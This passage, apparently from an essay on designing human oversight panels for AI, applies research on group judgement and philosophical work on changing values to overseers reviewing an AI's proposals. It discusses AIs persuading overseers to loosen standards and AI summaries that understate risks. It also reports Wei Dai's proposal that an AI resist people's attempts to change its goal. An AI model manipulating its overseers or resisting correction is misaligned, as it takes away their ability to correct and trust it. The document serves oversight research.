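*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information performed better on every kind of task the paper compared. Structured discussion and cooperation increased sharing. But teams shared less when members differed from one another or each knew different things, which is when sharing matters most.

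Disagreement can help a group make a better decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 three-person groups a similar task with four candidates. Groups whose members started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed found the best candidate significantly more often, even when every member was wrong at the start, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

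### Errors that stop cancelling out

A panel's average can be more accurate than most of its members, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when members see each other's estimates. They put 144 students in groups of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and neither on the rest.

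When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The estimates also tended to shift so that the true answer lay nearer the edge of their range, which made the narrow range a misleading sign of certainty. The students could not argue or put pressure on each other, which makes the result more striking but the experiment less like a real discussion.

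Influence is not always harmful. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced the pattern in a mathematical model and found that the net effect depends on how varied and accurate the initial estimates are.

Discussion can make a panel's collective estimate less accurate even as its members' individual estimates improve. Suppose the true risk that a data transfer will cause a leak is 20 per cent, and four overseers estimate it before and after a discussion.

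| | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 | Overseer 3 | Overseer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 14% | 30% | 34% | 22% |
| After | 26% | 27% | 29% | 30% | 28% |

Three of the four have moved closer to the truth, but the average has moved from 2 points too high to 8. Lorenz and colleagues cite the identity that explains this:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates.

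Before the discussion this is 108 − 104 = 4, and afterwards it is 66.5 − 2.5 = 64. The members' own errors shrank, but the variety that had cancelled them out shrank much more.

The same happens with votes. Suppose five overseers each miss the danger in a bad proposal 20 per cent of the time, and the panel follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the panel misses 5.8 per cent of bad proposals. But suppose that in some discussions the whole panel adopts one member's view. The correlation between the members' errors then equals the share of discussions in which this happens.

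| Correlation between errors | Bad proposals missed by 5 overseers | Bad proposals missed by 15 overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Hiring more overseers helps much less when their errors are correlated. A laboratory that pools the first verdicts its overseers give in private gets the result in the top row, provided nothing else has correlated their errors.

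This example assumes that the overseers learn nothing from each other. Discussion might bring out hidden facts and help each overseer miss fewer bad proposals. At a correlation of 0.5, discussion would have to cut their individual miss rate from 20 to about 10.5 per cent before the panel did as well as five independent votes. A panel therefore needs a procedure that lets members share facts without all adopting the same view.

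### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for this purpose. A coordinator asks each expert separately for an estimate and the reasons behind it, then sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts revise their answers in private. After several rounds, the coordinator takes the median or average as the panel's answer. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, they can change their minds without embarrassment, and a senior member's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's.

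In an early use of the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds and some adjustments by the researchers, the range was 167 to 360. Nobody could check the estimates against the true figure, so the experiment showed that the experts converged but not that they became more accurate.

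Later studies used questions with known answers. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi was more accurate than the average of people's first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

That seems to conflict with Lorenz's results, since his students also gave anonymous answers over several rounds. One difference is that the students saw only numbers, whereas Delphi panels can also see reasons. In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. A laboratory that uses Delphi should therefore pass on each overseer's reasons, after rewording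 any that would reveal who wrote them.

The IDEA protocol, which the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues developed in Australia, allows one open discussion. Its name gives the steps:

1. Investigate: each member researches the question and privately records a lowest, highest and best estimate, along with how confident they are that the truth lies in that range.
2. Discuss: members see everyone's estimates without names, then exchange evidence and clear up what the question means. A facilitator makes sure that everyone contributes, and nobody has to agree.
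3. Estimate: each member privately records a second set of estimates.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically, often by taking a simple average.

The discussion can reveal that two overseers disagree only because one counts a copy on a colleague's laptop as a leak and the other does not. In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported a test in which 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Feedback and discussion generally improved their estimates. Like tests of Delphi, such tests compare one round of answers with the next, so they do not measure whether people judge later cases better without the procedure.

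Both methods protect the private second estimate, but it is no longer independent. The laboratory should also store the first estimates so that it can check, on planted cases with known answers, whether the discussion moved the panel closer to the truth.

### Assigned and real dissenters

If disagreement helps groups, a laboratory could create it by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues compared this method with two others in groups making business decisions. In dialectical inquiry, half the group prepared a plan based on assumptions opposed to the other half's, and the two sides then debated. Consensus groups simply talked until they agreed.

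Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out good assumptions. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to work together again. On a panel that meets every week, overseers who dislike the procedure may begin to follow it without real effort.

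An appointed dissenter may also be less useful than a sincere one. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a person who really held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. The real dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions than any of the advocates. In a related study, a devil's advocate led people to produce more arguments for the view they already held, perhaps because they could dismiss the advocate's objections as part of a role.

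Schweiger compared devil's advocates with no organised dissent, and Nemeth compared them with real dissent, so both results can be true. A laboratory could first check the private verdicts for real dissent. If four overseers would approve a proposal and one would refuse it, the dissenter can speak first. If all five would approve, a devil's advocate is the only dissenter available within the panel.

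### Deliberative polling

Deliberative polling, developed by political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to show what a cross-section of the public would think after learning about an issue. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes America in One Room, a 2019 event in Dallas where 523 Americans discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They received balanced briefings checked by experts from both parties, talked in small groups with moderators, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. They took the same survey before and after.

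Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent, according to The Gazette, a Colorado newspaper. Many had worried that immigrants paid no tax or committed crimes, and they heard evidence on both points in the discussions. Democrats also shifted a long way on some issues, especially expensive social programmes.

Mixed groups seem to behave differently from the like-minded groups in Colorado. *Deliberative Distortions?* used data from 21 deliberative polls to check whether small groups became more uniform, more extreme or more like their socially advantaged members. It found no strong or routine tendency towards any of these across 2,601 combinations of group and issue. Any slight pattern was towards somewhat greater uniformity and towards moderation instead of extremism. But the Colorado groups differed in more than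 their membership, so it is unclear whether the mixture, the moderators or the briefings made the difference.

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants and a comparison group again about a year later. The participants voted differently from the comparison group in the 2020 election, which the researchers attributed to a lasting increase in political engagement. This does not show that every change of opinion on policy lasted.

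The briefing and the survey are the most useful parts for a laboratory. Two people who disagree about a proposal could write and check the briefing together, so that no AI supplies it. The survey would measure how far opinions had moved, but not whether they had improved.

### Discussion run by an AI

Moderators are expensive, and an AI could do part of their work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then selects the statement with the broadest predicted support. Members criticise that statement, the first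 model writes revised versions, and the members choose between them.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Many also changed their views, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave weight to the critics and did not simply repeat the majority's view. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

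Agreement does not show that a statement is accurate, however. These questions had no known answer, and the system did not check facts. A statement that everyone on an overseer panel can accept may leave out the objection that mattered. The mediator is also a source of exposure. Every member reads its text just before deciding, so if it understates a risk, the whole panel reads the understated version. Overseers may also read its summaries less critically than an AI's argument for its own proposal, because summaries look neutral. The experiments did not test mediators that have a stake in the outcome or that people use every day.

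Two experiments by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues come closer to an overseer's work. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), people judged the risk that defendants would reoffend, with advice from an AI. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. In a 2024 experiment, the researchers added a language model as a devil's advocate and found some evidence that groups relied on AI advice more appropriately when the advocate argued against it. A second AI could therefore help a panel resist the first, although a laboratory would have to make sure that the two did not share blind spots.

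A mediator's influence would be easier to limit if it only handled procedure. It could collect private verdicts, list in the members' own words any facts that only one of them had mentioned, and remind the panel to discuss those facts. Choosing which facts to list would still give it some influence, but a person could check the list against the members' notes.

### What a panel's records can reveal

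The records from these procedures can reveal pressure to conform. If an overseer privately refuses a proposal, votes with the panel to approve it, and privately refuses it again the next day, the overseer probably gave in without being convinced. If the later private verdict is to approve, the discussion changed the overseer's mind, for good or bad reasons. Under the flip model with an 8 per cent slip rate, someone whose settled view is to refuse would produce the sequence refuse, approve, refuse by chance in 0.92 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 6.8 per cent of cases. The laboratory therefore needs to see a rate well above that before it attributes the pattern to pressure from the panel.

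Unshared information is also easy to trace if each member writes a list of the facts they know before the meeting starts. Someone can then compare the lists with a transcript and count the facts that only one member knew and nobody mentioned.

The records, like a holdout comparison or a drift audit, don't reveal a mistake that every member brought in, including one caused by shared drift. In that case, the first verdicts will agree, no one will have a conflicting fact to share, and no real dissenter will come forward. A Delphi process will reach agreement in one round, and a devil's advocate would have to guess where the shared error lies.

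An AI assistant that all the members use can lead them into the same mistake. Suppose its summary misleads the whole panel on 6 per cent of bad proposals, but helps enough with the rest that each overseer misses only 4 per cent of those. Each overseer then misses about 10 per cent of bad proposals, half as many as without help. Yet the panel misses 6.1 per cent, slightly more than the 5.8 per cent that a panel of five unaided overseers would miss if their errors were independent. The private first verdicts look independent because the members have not yet spoken to each other, so their agreement looks like strong confirmation.

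The laboratory could expose such errors by withholding the summary from two of the five members, or by giving members assistants from different developers. If the two unaided members refuse a proposal that the other three approve, the panel has reason to check the summary. However, the unaided members will miss some bad proposals that the AI would have helped them catch. Using different assistants is a weaker protection, because developers train them on much of the same text and they may make the same mistake.

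## Whether earlier judgments should overrule later ones

A panel, an audit or a holdout group can show which judgment is right only where the laboratory already knows the answer, as it does with planted bugs. But suppose overseers used to stop the AI from reading employees' messages to look for data leaks, and now allow it because they care less about privacy at work and more about security. The facts are the same and everyone agrees on them, so no test can settle which judgment is right. Philosophers have argued over the same question about a single life, asking which values should decide when someone's values at 25 conflict with their values at 50.

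### Binding a later self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment, which means acting now to restrict one's own later choices. The economist Thomas Schelling collected modern examples, including one from a cocaine clinic in Denver. A patient who was a doctor could leave a letter with the clinic confessing drug use to the state medical board, and the clinic would post it if a test showed a relapse.

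Richard Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) explains why it can be rational to bind your later self. Suppose someone wants to spend five minutes on social media but would rather not log on at all than stay for half an hour. They know that once they log on they will want to stay, so without a way to bind themselves, the sensible plan is to stay away. If they first install an app that logs them off after five minutes, they can have their five minutes, which is better than staying away unless the app costs more than the visit is worth. Overseers could similarly agree, before they start work with a persuasive AI, that nobody may approve changes to the software that monitors the AI without an outsider's consent, whatever they come to think later.

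Temptation is an easy case because the change of mind is brief and people usually regret giving in. In 1984 Derek Parfit described a harder one. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He then makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing.

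Parfit held that a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can weaken. On this view, the wife may reasonably think that she made her promise to the young man and that his middle-aged successor cannot release her from it. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than Parfit thought and that his view of identity might be much harder to live by than he allowed.

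The story also depends on the reader's sympathy for the young man's ideals. Suppose a young landowner despises the peasants, fears that age will make him kinder, and has his wife promise never to let him give them anything. His reasoning has the same form, yet few people would want his wife to keep that promise. Anyone who wants to bind a later self therefore needs a reason to think the earlier values are better, other than that they came first.

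In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful about extending precommitment to institutions, stressing that people who write a constitution are often binding others instead of themselves. Likewise, if a third of a laboratory's staff leave every year, its old verdicts will often bind people who had no part in them. Pettigrew raises a related objection to the idea that a rational person should choose a plan and then stick to it. Someone who adopted a plan for their whole life could never act on a new preference, and he sees no reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control.

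### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors face this question with advance directives, in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy her days, painting and leafing through mystery novels. He imagined that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease she developed. If Margo then caught pneumonia, doctors would have to choose between following her directive and treating her because she now seemed happy.

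Dworkin argued that Margo's earlier judgment should prevail. He distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go well as a whole. Someone may care about not ending life in a state they consider degrading, and that interest persists even if they later stop thinking about it. Since Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, Dworkin thought respecting her autonomy meant following the view she formed when she could.

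The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that doctors should give priority to the patient's current interests. People who write directives while healthy may know little about living with dementia, and may not expect to enjoy any of it. Other patients can change their minds when they learn more about their condition, but Margo's directive would bind her to a guess she made before she had dementia. Dresser also doubted that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposed.

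In 1999 the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that both sides had overlooked many patients' remaining ability to value things. To value something, in her sense, is to think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and a person can do this without being able to survey a whole life. A patient who still takes pride in helping others has values, and Jaworska thought carers should help such patients act on their current values. Under her argument, the earlier self could decide only once the patient had lost the ability to value.

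Dworkin's argument gives little support for letting overseers' earlier verdicts overrule their later ones in a laboratory, because overseers who have worked with an AI can still reason about their standards and often know more than they did. It applies better when they can no longer understand why they once refused something. Jaworska's approach suggests asking what the later person can still do. An overseer who can state the old reason fairly and explain what is wrong with it has a stronger claim to be heard than one who can't remember why anyone objected.

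### Values that people cannot judge beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to distrust the earlier self. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent may do both. Someone without children can collect parents' reports, but cannot work out from them what it would be like to love the particular child they would have. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

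If she is right, overseers who have never worked with an AI may be unable to assess the values they would gain from doing so, and their refusal to endorse those values is weaker evidence against them. But a convert to a destructive cult could also say that outsiders can't understand. The fact that outsiders can't imagine an experience is no evidence that it improves anyone's judgment. An overseer's choices also affect customers and the public, who did not agree to let the overseer's values change.

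In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who deliberately try to acquire new values. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music but doesn't yet. Her present tastes can't fully justify the effort, but she hopes to understand the reasons for it better once she can hear what she now misses. For Callard, the later self sets the standard that the earlier one is trying to reach. A recruit learning to judge software security is in a similar position, and binding recruits to their first verdicts would defeat the purpose of training them.

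Callard's argument covers people who are working towards a value they already partly grasp. An overseer who has become more permissive after months of reading justifications may not have sought the change or even noticed it. Her account gives that overseer's later self no authority over the earlier one.

### Weighing past, present and future values

Pettigrew proposes a compromise that treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, each with its own values. Whoever decides now does so for the whole group and should use a weighted average of its members' values. He develops the method in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) and applies it to government policy in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022).

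His main example is someone deciding whether to adopt a child. Each self assigns a number to the value of a life, and the present self gives its own number three-quarters of the weight and its future self's number a quarter. In both cases below, someone who stays child-free keeps the same values, so the child-free life has a single number.

| Case | Parenthood, valued by the present self | Parenthood, valued by the future parent | Weighted value of parenthood | Value of staying child-free |
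|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

In the first case, the weighted value is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The present self would rather stay child-free, but the future parent would love the child so much that adopting is better. In the second case, the present self slightly prefers parenthood, but the future parent would value life so much less that it is better not to adopt.

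The result depends heavily on the weights and on how strongly each self feels. If the present self gives the new life the value m and the alternative the value n, and the future self would give the new life the value k, the future self's weight must exceed

(n − m) / (k − m)

for the new life to win. Pettigrew applies this to a woman choosing between a career in conservation and one in the police, which would change her values to fit the job. With m = 2, n = 6 and k = 18, she should join the police only if she gives her future self more than a quarter of the weight. For the happy parent the threshold is (12 − 8)/(128 − 8), or about 3 per cent.

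If an AI made overseers intensely enthusiastic about a new standard, that standard would win even if their future selves were given very little weight. Pettigrew answers that people may give less weight to selves whose values are far from their own. He describes a man who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that by retirement he will want to leave the money to his children. The more the older man wants this, the further his values are from the younger man's, so his weight falls and the younger man should sign. This works only if the weight falls fast enough. When the future self's enthusiasm doubles, its weight has to fall by at least half to cancel the effect. A rule based on distance also discounts a much wiser later self as heavily as one corrupted by an AI.

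A past self who made sacrifices that benefit the present one may have earned some weight for its values. Pettigrew's example is a physics student who once wanted to be a musician. She spent years practising music and studying so that she could afford that career, and she owes her university place to that work. A self whose values the present self finds morally abhorrent need get no weight. But an overseer who has drifted may also find the old standards abhorrent, so this exception can excuse ignoring good standards as well as bad ones.

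Pettigrew's formula, which averages the values of a person's different selves, would be difficult to apply in a laboratory. The selves' numbers have to be on the same scale, because otherwise averaging them is like averaging temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Nobody knows whether an overseer's "very serious" in 2024 expressed as much concern as the same words do in 2026. Pettigrew is also asking what is good for the person choosing, whereas overseers decide on behalf of other people. All of an overseer's selves could agree to risk customers' data and still have no right to do so.

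His discussion of people who have not settled on any weights is more directly useful. He thinks a government may sometimes steer them towards a choice they would have made after reflection, but not towards values it has picked for them, because it would then be shaping what citizens want, much like party propaganda in schools. He suggests the worry may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life. The same objection would apply to an AI company that trained overseers to share its view on cases where they had no settled view.

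### Protected people and people who were there

In 2018 Wei Dai proposed that an AI's final goal refer to the values that a group of people protected from corruption would hold after reflection. The group would be detailed computer copies of human brains, living together in a familiar, supportive virtual world that manipulators couldn't reach. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from real people. If real people's values became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to work out what the simulated people would want and stop relying on real people.

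Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarised the proposal as letting the AI ignore real people when they began to contradict each other. Dai corrected him, saying the AI should start consulting its model of the protected people as soon as it could, because real people might all become corrupted in the same direction and never disagree. He added that it should resist attempts by real people to change its final goal. This extreme form of precommitment would also prevent people from correcting an error in the goal.

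Shah said that he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from a distance. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique. Hitchens agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind, though he must already have known that it was very unpleasant. Shah also pointed out that the real world would be unfamiliar to people who had lived only in a sheltered one, so their judgment might fail there for the reason Dai feared.

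Paul Christiano answered that this objection works against some kinds of idealisation but not in general. If people think an experience would improve their views, their idealised versions can choose to have it. Dai agreed and said that the protected people could have such experiences once they had found a safe way, whereas real people have to face strange new situations before they are ready. Shah conceded that he had misread the proposal. It was meant to let people choose when to have experiences that might corrupt their values, and he had thought it was meant to keep them away from such experiences. He took back his claim about trusting real people more.

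Some difficulties remained. Shah noted that an idealised person might refuse to be waterboarded even if the experience mattered for deciding what to do for others. Christiano accepted that idealisation could itself change people, for instance if they concluded they were living in a simulation. Another participant observed that the protected people's advantage would come entirely from their surroundings, since they would be no wiser in themselves and might be worse if the simulation was inaccurate.

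A laboratory could show the holdouts, who have not yet been exposed to the AI, its strongest arguments in small doses, after they have recorded their own views and with time to recover between sessions. If they then reach the same conclusion as the working overseers, it becomes harder to blame the overseers' change of view on pressure or fatigue, though both groups may have fallen for the same bad argument.

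### Marks of legitimate change

A laboratory cannot reliably separate growth from corruption by asking whether the earlier self would have endorsed the new view. Before the experience that taught him better, Hitchens would have rejected the opinion he came to hold. The test would also reject a happy parent's new values, which the same person did not share before having children.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use people's later judgments to decide when a government may nudge them, which means steering them by how it presents a choice, without removing any option. Their test is whether people would be glad of the nudge afterwards if they had all the relevant information and were thinking clearly. Pettigrew reports an objection from Paul and Sunstein that a nudge can change the values people use to judge it. In his version, a government uses subliminal messages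 and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant person into adopting a child. The person comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and is glad it did so.

An AI that completely persuaded its overseers would pass the same test for the same reason. Asking people both before and after doesn't solve the problem either. The unhappy parent rates parenthood above being child-free both beforehand (128 to 120) and afterwards (12 to 8), but would have been far better off without children.

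Another possibility is to accept a changed judgment if nobody manipulated the person, but judgments can also go wrong without manipulation. Nobody tried to influence what the students in Levari's experiments considered an unethical study, yet their idea of one widened, and they could not all have been right both before and after. Manipulation can also lead to a sound verdict. If an AI frightens overseers with an invented story about a data leak, they may check a server and find a real weakness that they had missed for years. The laboratory should object to the story but still repair the server.

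Reversibility is also a poor test of whether to trust a change in judgment. Pettigrew describes gamblers who become willing to lose much more money when they sit down at the poker table. Their attitude reverts when they leave, but the money is gone. Parents seldom stop loving their children, and Hitchens could not unlearn what waterboarding was like, but permanence does not make either change suspect. Whether the laboratory can undo a decision matters a great deal for how long it can tolerate being wrong, but not for whether the new view is right.

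### After an audit alarm

Each test can still raise a question worth investigating, and a laboratory has to act while philosophers disagree. When an audit shows a shift, the laboratory could first pause irreversible approvals of the affected kind, such as copying data to outside companies, and the use of recent verdicts on those proposals to train the next model. Work on other proposals could continue. The pause would need a fixed end date, because otherwise the old standard would stay in force by default.

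During the pause, overseers could spend a few weeks away from the AI's justifications and then judge the cases again. Much of an AI's persuasive effect fades within weeks, so some verdicts may revert. That would suggest the change was closer to temptation than to conversion, although overseers might also revert because they had forgotten good arguments.

With the flip model's earlier figures, an 8 per cent slip rate and 5 per cent of views changed, about 182 new verdicts in an archive of 1,000 will differ from the record, but only about 43 of those reflect a changed view. To find the cases worth discussing, the laboratory can have the overseers judge the 182 again and keep those on which they repeat the new verdict. About 109 would remain. Some 39 of these reflect a changed view, while in about 64 others the old verdict was a slip that went against what the overseers thought at the time.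 If the laboratory gave the old verdicts a veto, it would therefore enforce more slips than views the overseers had actually held.

A mixed panel could then examine the 109 cases. It might include current overseers, holdouts, someone who left before the AI arrived, and an outsider who could be harmed by a bad decision, such as a customer whose data is at stake. Members would see both verdicts and the reasons for each, without dates or AI-written text, and would record their own views before discussing them. Shah hoped that training could rid supervisors of such weaknesses, but Dai worried that putting a small group of highly trained supervisors in charge would itself corrupt them. Changing the panel's members regularly would reduce that risk.

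Some disagreements will turn out to be about facts, which the panel can look up. In others, one side may be unable to explain the other's reasons, which is a sign that somebody has forgotten or never learned something. The remaining cases, like reading employees' messages, will be disagreements about values, and the panel needs a temporary rule for them. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the stricter standard is right, refusing is the better choice when a wrongful approval would do more than 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. This rule treats uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, which some philosophers reject, and the panel would have to estimate the harms under each standard.

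Such a rule protects the stricter view, whether old or new. If overseers used to let the AI read messages and now refuse, the panel should be as slow to overturn the new restriction as it would have been to abandon an old one. When the panel accepts a changed standard, the laboratory should keep the old verdict and its reasons alongside the new ones, so that a later panel with more experience can reopen the case.
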